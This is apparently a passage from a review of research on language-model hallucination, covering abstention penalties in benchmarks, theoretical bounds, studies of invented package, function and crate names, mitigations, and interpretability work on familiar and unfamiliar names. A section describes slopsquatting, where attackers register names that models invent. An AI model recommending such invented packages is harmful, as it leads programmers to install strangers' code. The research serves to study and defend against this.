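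| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's fix to a piece of software passes the project's tests. The paper proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to established benchmarks like these and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

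Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They added a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, while the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent of the questions. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank GPT-5 lower with the safeguard than without it.

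A one-point penalty reversed the ranking, so all four models scored better with the safeguard than without it. Stating the penalty in the question also changed how the models answered. Without the safeguard, it raised Grok 4's score under the one-point penalty from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

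This is good evidence that current models can abstain more often than they do, and that accuracy scores discourage developers from making them do so, but weaker evidence that benchmarks cause the hallucinations in released products. Kalai and colleagues changed only the instructions and scoring for finished models. To test the causal claim, someone would have to change what a developer optimises and then measure the resulting model.

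### Innovation without calibration

The bound leaves open whether a badly calibrated model can avoid hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that bad calibration is not enough to prevent it. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training data, and the innovation rate as the total probability given to such statements. If the training data are all true, every hallucination is also an innovation. It is harder to show that innovation almost always comes with hallucination.

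Their proof keeps two of the earlier assumptions, that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If the world contains at most K facts and there are |U| unseen statements, each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. So as soon as a model gives some probability to even one of them, it hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. A second result covers the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ (δ is again the allowed chance of failure):

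hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (δ|U|))

With 1,000 facts, a million unseen statements and δ = 0.01, at least 90 percent of the innovation is false. The formula includes neither calibration nor the size of the training set. More data can lower the innovation rate, but the remaining innovation is still mostly false.

The result depends on defining a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment with small word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But the human and machine judges decided only whether each generated text could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on truth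 might reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

The easiest assumption to attack is that all unseen statements are equally likely. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a "frontier" of plausible candidates. The training data make these more likely to be true than random statements, but don't settle whether they are. If a model's frontier statements are true with average probability γ, it produces γ/(1 − γ) true ones for each false one. At γ = 0.5, it produces one hallucination for each discovery.

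To test this, they trained two open models on chemical formulas recorded by November 2024 and asked the models for materials that were added to the database later. The models found more of these new materials when a larger share of the training examples came from combinations of elements seen only once. On unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations rose together. Facts that appear only once in training are therefore associated with useful novelty as well as error, at least where the subject has patterns to learn.

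### Does the theory cover invented names?

Names have such patterns. A model that has read many Python programs learns that web packages often start with `flask-` and that package names rarely contain spaces. It can learn these patterns the same way it learns spelling, and they explain why invented names look right. But they don't determine whether anyone has published a package under a particular well-formed name. When Lanyado registered `arangodb` on npm, the name became real without any change in its form or in the model's training data, and no rule about names could have predicted the date.

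Kalai and Vempala compare an invented book title with an inequality such as 17 < 124398, supposing that nobody has ever written down either. The inequality follows from rules, so a model can safely produce it for the first time, but a title has to belong to an existing book. Package names fall between the two, much closer to the title, and form what Uzunoglu and colleagues call a frontier. If one in ten plausible but unseen names existed (a hypothetical figure), a model guessing among them would produce nine invented names for every real one.

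Kalai and Vempala say that the bound probably does not explain the fake citations of 2023. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so most articles and books should appear several times in the training data, on personal pages, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Few would then count as facts seen once, and the bound would require hardly any invention. They suggest limited capacity as the cause, since a network has to store an enormous number of things besides titles. Kalai and colleagues similarly attribute the fake citations to a poor representation, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data.

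That diagnosis is inferred from how publications circulate, without a count of titles in a training set. It is more convincing for titles than for complete citations. Many pages that mention an article omit its DOI, volume or page numbers, so the full citation may be rare even when the title is common. This would fit GPT-3.5's frequent errors in the volume and page numbers of real works.

The theory applies even less to the programmer's missing `payments.py`. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors about a document in its input, because a filter could compare the answer with the document and throw out the mistakes. When an upload fails, there is no document to compare, but the input still shows that the file is missing. A model can follow a simple rule to give the valid answer "I don't see that file", so no bound makes inventing `retry_with_backoff()`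 unavoidable. The grading argument applies more directly, since a test that gives no credit for pointing out the missing file favours a model that names a function.

### Abstaining and looking things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which shares authors with the 2023 paper, argues that hallucination is not inevitable, despite the earlier paper's title. Its counterexample is a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it fails as a model of language because it does not reproduce how people write. This also makes it badly calibrated, so the bound does not apply to it.

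A model that abstains to avoid errors answers fewer questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, so the difficulty is to avoid errors while still answering a large range of questions. Cohen and colleagues met the same difficulty with their "I don't know" token on PopQA.

Training after pretraining moves models away from calibration. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding preferred answers, and less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. However, the exam measured calibration over four answer letters rather than over statements, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. By Das and Srivastava's argument, losing calibration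 helps a model only if it puts less probability on unseen statements or obtains some information about which of them are true.

Looking facts up supplies the missing information. Kalai and Vempala favour consulting a database of facts while the model writes, even one built entirely from the training data, because a database does not blend its entries. This works unusually well for package names because a registry lists every package it offers. One query shows whether a name exists there, however rarely the name occurred in training.

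Search does not change the scoring, however. If a search returns nothing useful and the benchmark gives no credit for abstaining, guessing is still the better choice. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, whatever a model's size or search ability, because some questions cannot be answered. For example, a model cannot find out the name of a function in a file it never received, unless it asks the programmer to send the file again.

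## From 2024: what invented package and function names are made of

Package names are the easiest invented references to collect in bulk, because a program can look each one up in a registry. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) checked the package names in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Lanyado had earlier tried a few hundred questions. The 2024 requests were ordinary programming tasks with no planted nonexistent names, so the models supplied every invented name.

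### Counting them

Half of the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had a model turn the descriptions of widely downloaded packages into one-sentence programming tasks. Three of the 16 models were commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and the other 13 were open models such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder.

The code alone does not show which packages it needs, because an `import` line names a module, whose name may differ from the package's. The researchers therefore took package names from the install commands in the answers, asked each model which packages its code needed, and separately asked it which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the lists of PyPI and npm packages of January 10, 2024.

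The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7 percent) were invented, including 205,474 distinct names. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the names they gave, and the open models 21.7 percent. The lowest rate was 3.59 percent, for GPT-4 Turbo in Python, and the highest was 35.71 percent, for the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama in JavaScript. In Python, every model invented names more often on topics that had become popular within the past year.

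Spracklen and colleagues describe these rates as a lower bound, since someone might already have registered some of the invented names. But a simple comparison with the registry can also overstate the rates, because it marks Python modules such as `os` and `math` as invented when they come with the language and are not on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that this error added 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points to the Python rates of eight small open models. It can't have added that much to GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent, but it may account for part of the open models' rates.

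In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the 2024 study's prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names were invented, about the same as for the best models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8 percent, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed among models at this level. The gap remains for small models, where Djire and colleagues found an average rate of 29.7 percent in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, even after correcting for standard modules.

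Churilov's first published rates were about a quarter higher. Many of the names counted as invented turned out to be the correct names for importing real packages, as `rest_framework` is for `djangorestframework`.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

Lanyado had suspected that outdated training data caused the inventions, in which case many of the invented packages would once have existed. Spracklen and colleagues compared the 76,489 distinct Python package names that the models had invented with a list of 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI. Only 133 of the invented names, or 0.17 percent, were on the list, so deleted packages explain almost none of them.

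Typing errors don't explain most of the invented names either. The researchers measured how many single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions separate each invented Python name from the nearest real one. This number, the Levenshtein distance, was one or two for 13.4 percent of the names, three to five for 37.9 percent, and six or more for 48.6 percent. They concluded that names at a distance of ten or more probably share no theme with a real package.

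But an invented name can be many edits away from a real one and still be made of familiar parts. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `securehashlib`, a made-up package for storing passwords safely. It is six edits away from Python's real `hashlib`, one for each letter of "secure", yet both halves of the name are ordinary. Edit distance measures spelling, so it cannot distinguish a random string from two common words joined.

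In Churilov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to write code that records how a program performs and sends the data elsewhere. It imported `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, which exists, and `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which does not. Both names combine the word "exporter" with a kind of data and a destination. Every part of the second name is common in this family of packages, and the order is right, so each token is a good prediction from the ones before it.

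### Real things at the wrong level

Sometimes a model uses the name of something real but treats it as a different kind of thing. The main evidence comes from the programming language Rust, where installable packages are called crates and each crate organises its code into modules. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave six models 2,794 tasks and extracted 48,494 crate names from the resulting programs. They counted 10,779 of these, or 22.23 percent, as invented.

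According to Zheng and colleagues, 45.47 percent of the invented crates were real modules that the models treated as separate crates. The most common was `thread`, which is part of Rust's standard library and needs no installation. They suggest that the models carry over a pattern from Python, where modules and packages have similar import lines, to Rust, which separates the two more strictly.

This explanation is plausible, but the figure is less reliable than it looks. A Rust program that begins with `use std::thread;` can then correctly call `thread::spawn`. One of the study's extraction rules treats whatever comes before the double colon as a crate name, so it could count this correct code as an invention. The second most frequent name, `duration`, is probably the standard type `Duration`, which correct programs also use before a double colon. Five of the ten most frequent names are real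 Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as `tu32` and `thashset`, perhaps because the extraction program misread tab characters. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their parser may have mistaken other identifiers for crates.

Such errors would also explain why almost nothing changed the rate. It was 20.41 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model (half a billion parameters) and 20.07 percent for the largest (32 billion). Raising the temperature from 0 to 5 moved the largest model's rate by less than half a percentage point. Djire and colleagues avoided the parsing problem by asking models to list Rust packages, and they found an effect of size. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma invented 39.9 percent of its Rust package names, while the 4-billion-parameter version invented 18.5 percent.

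The same problem casts doubt on another of the Rust study's findings. Of the remaining invented names, weighted by how often they occurred, 86.48 percent were within five edits of a real crate's name. The researchers inferred that models tend to leave out hyphens, writing `httpresponse` for `http-response`. But `HttpResponse` is also a type in a popular Rust web library, and a program that uses it correctly could yield the same string once the extractor lowercases it.

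JavaScript has a clearer case of a name at the wrong level. Ember, a framework for building websites, has modules with names such as `@ember/service`, which look exactly like npm package names. Ember supplies these modules inside its main package, so code can import them, but a command to install one by name fails. All five models in Churilov's study produced names of this kind.

### Names from another language

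A model may also give a name that is right in one programming language when the request is for another. The LangChain library, for example, is `langchain` in Python but `langchainrb` in Ruby, so a model that uses the Python name for Ruby recommends the wrong package. Krishna and colleagues found that Ruby's registry also has a package called `langchain`, apparently unrelated to the LangChain project. Checking that the name is in the registry would not catch the mistake.

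Spracklen and colleagues compared the Python package names that models had invented with the registries of nine other languages and platforms. They found 8.7 percent of the names on npm and 0.9 percent on the other eight combined. They attribute the npm matches to confusion between Python and JavaScript. Some of the overlap must be coincidence, though. At the time, npm held 5.1 million packages and PyPI 573,000, so any plausible English name is more likely to be on npm, whether or not the model ever saw it there.

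Zheng and colleagues examined invented Rust names that occurred more than ten times and were not modules. They judged that 38.9 percent came from other languages or platforms, including `queryparser` from Python and `winuser` from Windows. But `winuser` could equally be a name from the wrong level, since it is also a module inside a Rust crate for Windows programming. A name often fits more than one origin, so nobody can yet say what share of invented names comes from each.

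### Functions and parameters in real libraries

A model may also call a function that does not exist in a real library. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, wrote 622 tasks for the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. Each task is a short Python program that stops just before a function call, with a comment describing the next step. They also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code.

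GPT-4o wrote a valid call in 93.66 percent of the tasks whose function appeared more than 100 times in that collection, 78.67 percent of those whose function appeared 11 to 100 times, and 38.58 percent of those whose function appeared ten times or fewer. In roughly a third of the tasks in this last group, or about half of the failures, it called a function that does not exist. In the other failures, it used wrong arguments or called a real function that did something else. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and current ones probably know more of these functions. The decline with rarity is consistent with the statistical argument about rare facts.

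In one of the study's examples, the comment in the program was "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", and the model called `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The model had made the name by joining the first four words of the comment with underscores, just as the word "retry" in the programmer's question led to `retry_with_backoff()`.

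Models have even more trouble with functions in private code. A pilot study in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) used 100 calls to public libraries and 100 calls to functions in an internal project at Huawei. On average, four open models invented 12.75 percent of the library calls and 85.25 percent of the project calls. The project resembles `payments.py` in that its function names do not appear in public code. The models were old and small, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than the exact figures.

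Models invent parameters, the named settings that a function accepts, in the same way. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give the example of `CountVectorizer`, a Python tool that counts the words in a text. A model set its real parameter `stop_words` and then a nonexistent one, `punctuation_pattern`. The invented name has the same ending as a real parameter, `token_pattern`, and a meaning that suits the task.

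Another of their examples, `use_line_collection` in the plotting library Matplotlib, is probably recall instead. Older versions of Matplotlib accepted that parameter, and the model may have learned it from code written for those versions. Their manual review also found that, on two of the three benchmarks, more than a third of the apparent hallucinations came from tasks that did not make clear what the input or output should be.

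An invented function name can be completely unlike the real one. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a Java example in which a model wrote `setCubic` where the correct method was `checkIntervalContains`.

### The same invention again

Many invented package names are not random slips, because they recur when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases and never came back in 39 percent. About 3 percent of the names came back exactly once.

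A name is likely to appear in all ten runs only if its probability in each run is very high. If that probability is q, the name appears in all ten with probability q¹⁰. At q = 0.27, the illustrative probability of `retry_with_backoff()`, this would happen in about two of every million sets of ten runs. At q = 0.99, it would happen in 90 percent of them. So for many of these prompts, the model must assign nearly all its probability to one name that does not exist.

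The temperature settings may have contributed. In the main test, the models wrote code at 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, which is almost the same as always taking the most probable token. If the repeated runs used the same settings, the lists would hardly vary, but packages tied to one particular piece of code could easily disappear when the code changed.

The temperature experiments show that randomness adds inventions but is not their only source. The GPT models' invention rates rose only slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1, but GPT-3.5 reached 31.8 percent at 2, the maximum. Open models allow temperatures up to 5, and near that limit they invented more packages than they named correctly. However, excluding improbable tokens before each draw did not reduce the inventions, and the average rate rose slightly. Djire and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which always picks the most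 probable token, lowered the average rate of their small models only from 29.7 to 25.6 percent. Most of the remaining inventions therefore come from the model's most probable tokens.

In 2024, 81 percent of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. This figure overstates how much the inventions differ between models, because a name that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs hundreds of times. Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names in 2026. All five models had produced the same 104 of them, which make up less than 5 percent of the list but, by the paper's counts, 42 percent of all invented mentions. Separately trained models can produce the same wrong name if they have learned from similar text. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and that models extend naming conventions to packages that don't follow them.

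### Strangers can register the name

A package name that language models keep inventing can be dangerous because PyPI and npm let almost anyone publish under an unused name. Slopsquatting means registering such a name so that people who follow a model's recommendation install a stranger's code. A name invented only once is of little use for this, but one that a model invents every time, or that several companies' models invent, may reach many programmers.

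Within about six months, someone had registered only 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, or about 1 percent. At least one of these packages contained malware, and the publisher of another said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, so the number of attacks is unknown. Defenders register names too. Krishna and colleagues found a harmless package called `arangodb` in Ruby's registry. A security engineer wrote its description, which warns people not to trust package names from ChatGPT. Lanyado had registered the same name on npm in 2023.

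Churilov meant to send the list of names shared by all five models only to security teams, but also put it in a public repository by mistake. This made it possible to test whether publishing such names encourages people to register them. Six months later, someone had registered 1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others, almost the same proportion. But the study was small and could have detected only a rise to about 10 percent or more.

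The models also suggested the names of at least 23 malicious packages that the registries had removed. These names were not strictly inventions, because the packages had once existed.

### Reducing the rate

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models. First, they added five statements about real, relevant packages to each prompt, a form of retrieval. Second, they asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid and, if the reply was no, had it answer again, up to five times. Third, they trained the models further (fine-tuning) on the models' earlier answers, with all the invented packages removed.

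| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B: invented packages | CodeLlama 7B: invented packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Asking the model to check | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three together | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, CodeLlama's score fell from 19.6 to 16.4 percent. DeepSeek's fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent, too large a loss to justify the reduction in invented packages.

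Later work suggests that this loss is avoidable. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) use training to raise the probability of real package names and lower that of invented ones, while holding all other tokens close to their original probabilities. The procedure also keeps generating new versions of the prompts that lead to invented names, so that the model does not merely learn to avoid a fixed list. This cut the rate of invented packages by 88 percent, while scores on standard programming tests held steady. The method depends on a registry to decide which names are real, so a package that an attacker has already registered would count as a good recommendation.

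Retrieval has a different weakness, which is that irrelevant material can displace what the model already knows. In the tests by Djire and colleagues, retrieval reduced inventions in Python, Ruby and Rust but increased them in JavaScript for seven of eight models. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect with documentation. For common functions, the small model StarCoder2-3B wrote valid calls 84.39 percent of the time without documentation. That share fell to 67.32 percent when it received documentation that was for the right function only half the time.

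The self-check depends on whether a model can detect names it has invented. Spracklen and colleagues mixed real and invented names from each model's output and asked the model about each name, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75 percent of the time. CodeLlama labelled most names as valid, which explains why the self-check hardly lowered its rate of invented names.

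## From 2024: recognition, recall and guessing inside the network

Asking a model whether a package is valid shows only how it answers questions about the name. From 2024, researchers also looked inside the networks for differences in how they process real and invented names. Most used small open models, whose internal states anyone can record and alter.

All of these models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of the text so far and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, with each head weighting those tokens in its own way, and feed-forward blocks work on one token's vector at a time. The output layer then compares the last token's vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. These comparisons give the scores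 that softmax turns into probabilities.

### Copying from the input

When a model repeats a name from its input, a small set of attention heads does most of the copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these retrieval heads by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asking a question that only the needle answers. In one test, the needle was a sentence naming a sandwich in Dolores Park, eaten in sunny weather, as the best activity in San Francisco.

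A head gets credit for copying a token if the model writes that token while the head is giving most of its attention to the same token in the needle. Its score is then:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and set the threshold for a retrieval head at an average score of 0.1. In models from four families, about 3 to 6 percent of heads reached that threshold, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Chat models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models, so the ability seems to develop in pretraining. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same score to find retrieval heads.

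The score measures where a head attends, but not whether the model depends on it, so Wu and colleagues tested this by disabling heads. With the 50 highest-scoring heads disabled, about 5 percent of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Disabling random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest heads were disabled, answers were incomplete, such as one that mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all the retrieval heads disabled, a model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a plausible suggestion for San Francisco that was not in the needle.

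Models sometimes made up an answer even when no heads were disabled. In those cases, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. In other cases, they retrieved the wrong part of the text, so an answer copied from the input can also be wrong.

Disabling retrieval heads made almost no difference when Mistral-7B answered exam questions from stored knowledge without writing out its reasoning. On questions about recent news articles in the input, disabling them cut the score by up to 23.1 percent. Copying and recall must therefore depend on at least partly different components. If the upload of `payments.py` had worked, heads like these would probably have copied `charge_again` from the file. Without the file, they have nothing to copy, but the rest of the network can still write a fluent reply.

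A source number in an answer is weaker evidence than it seems that the model copied the answer from that source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation when answering from a supplied document, and found that many attention heads and feed-forward blocks act together. It argues that such citations can make an answer look verifiable even when it is not grounded in the document. The study did not trace the components that write the answer, so nobody knows how much the two sets overlap.

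### Recalling a stored fact

To recall facts about a name, a model first assembles the name from its tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in the early layers of Llama-2-7B, the vector at the last token of a name such as "Neil Young" rapidly loses information about the separate tokens. This suggests that the network has replaced them with a representation of the whole name.

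Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, followed the remaining steps in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used activation patching, which means copying part of the internal state from one run into another and measuring how far the output changes. For a prompt such as "The film *12 Angry Men* was directed by", the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Early attention heads merge the tokens of the title into the vector at its last token.
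2. Early feed-forward blocks add stored information about the film to that vector. (Ferrando and colleagues take this step from earlier research.)
3. Later attention heads pick out the attribute that the prompt asks for and move it to the final position, where the output layer can turn it into a name.

Recall can also involve two facts, one after the other. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal signals that stood for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they suppressed these signals and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment applied the test of a changed source inside the network, and the answer changed with the stored fact, as one would predict.

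Sometimes the network recalls facts about the wrong subject. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the prompt describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist. The network's internal state drifts towards Elon Musk, because training text links founding several technology companies with Musk far more often than with Ganor.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To find signals like the one for Texas, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of directions from a list of many thousands. Training penalises it for using many directions at once, so it describes each vector with only a few. Researchers call these directions features. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, then test the label by adding the feature's direction to the model's internal vector, or removing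 it, and checking how the output changes.

Ferrando and colleagues used this method to look for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 about their attributes. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they then calculated:

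separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For features of unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the highest-ranked, which excluded features that worked for only one kind, such as basketball players. The best ones were in the middle layers. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature.

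They next added these directions to the internal state of the 2-billion-parameter chat model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often than normal, and it made up facts about a nonexistent basketball player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction reduced refusals much more than adding the known-name direction did. The added vector was about twice as long as the state itself, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

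The same directions affect recall. The attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced that attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-name direction increased it. An unfamiliar name can therefore make the model more likely to decline and leave it with less stored information to use if it answers anyway.

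The autoencoder had learned these features from the base model, yet they changed how the chat model behaved. Recognition therefore probably develops in pretraining, and later training connects it to abstention. But it has little effect on what the model says about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a certain player or song, the model leaned towards yes even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

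A real but obscure player and an invented one can both count as unknown, because the label depends on what the model can recall. None of these features therefore measures whether something exists.

### Four questions for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues did a similar study of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million features replaced the neurons of its feed-forward blocks. They used the copy to graph which features strengthened or weakened which others as it produced a given answer. They then tested the graph by changing the same features in the original model.

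| Question | Answer | State of the "can't answer" features |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declined to name one | Active |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Suppressed by features for known names and answers |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declined to name one | Active, with no known-answer features to suppress them |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper by other people | Partly suppressed by weakly active known-name and known-answer features |

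Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. The next words had to name a sport, and the model had no information about which one he played. In the chat format, it apologised and said it had no record of him. The graph shows one group of features pushing towards the name of a sport and a stronger group, labelled "can't answer", pushing towards the apology. Features that are active in almost any chat prompt switch on the second group. Haiku therefore declines by default in a conversation, and an unfamiliar name strengthens that tendency.

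A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues activated these features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical".

**Josh Batson** is one of the paper's authors, and Haiku answered that it could not confidently name a paper of his. The circuit was much the same as for Batkin. Activating the known-answer features made the model invent an answer here too, and the effect grew with the strength of the activation.

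**Andrej Karpathy.** Haiku credited Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". He didn't write that paper, but it exists, so Haiku misattributed a real work rather than inventing one. It's still a useful case because Haiku should have declined to answer, as it did for Batson. Several of the features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the familiar name activated them even though the model could not recall a paper that Karpathy wrote. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and Haiku declined.

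Once the model is answering, it guesses from what it associates with Karpathy, so it is likely to give a famous title in the field. For a narrower topic with no such title, the most likely answer could be one it makes up. The circuit explains why the model answers at all, but not whether the title will belong to a real paper.

Lindsey and colleagues had to change features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku decline to say which sport Jordan plays. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. So the Karpathy result shows that a familiar name can keep the model from declining to answer, but not how many of the fake citations in circulation arose this way.

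### Familiarity without the facts

There was also a gap between recognising a name and knowing facts about it in a more systematic test. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and about similar sets of cities, writers and musicians. Before a model wrote anything, Brzezinka measured how widely the activity in its feed-forward blocks was spread. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of at least 0.95 in every set. It separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so it was not simply picking up odd features of the invented names.

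Even the smallest model distinguished famous names almost perfectly, but larger models recalled more facts. Under strict grading, the smallest model answered correctly for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest for 19. The strict grader failed some answers only because they were cut short, and a more lenient grader raised the counts to 6 and 33. The models hardly ever used the signal to abstain. Their 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, included two refusals and one hedged reply.

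A developer could make a model abstain whenever a name is unfamiliar, but this would also block correct answers. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that such a rule abstains more often on obscure real subjects. The same could happen with rarely used packages. The paper also found that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

The evidence on package names still comes mostly from model outputs. In an example from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), a programmer wants Python packages for the tools of ECMWF, a European weather centre. Llama-3.1-8B suggests the valid packages `cffi` and `iris`, but also the invalid `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`. The paper argues that the cause is an unreliable boundary between valid and nonexistent names, not simply a lack of knowledge, since the model names some packages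 correctly. `ecmwfr` has a more specific explanation, because it is the name of a package for another programming language, R.

Recognizing names also helps less when the model supplies the name itself. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found respond at the last token of a name, so they can't respond to an invented name until the model has written it. The programmer's question about `payments.py` contains no unfamiliar name that could trigger a warning, because "retry function" is a familiar phrase and `payments.py` is an ordinary file name.

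### A model that answers by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and answers only when something overrides that default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found the opposite in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, the model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147.

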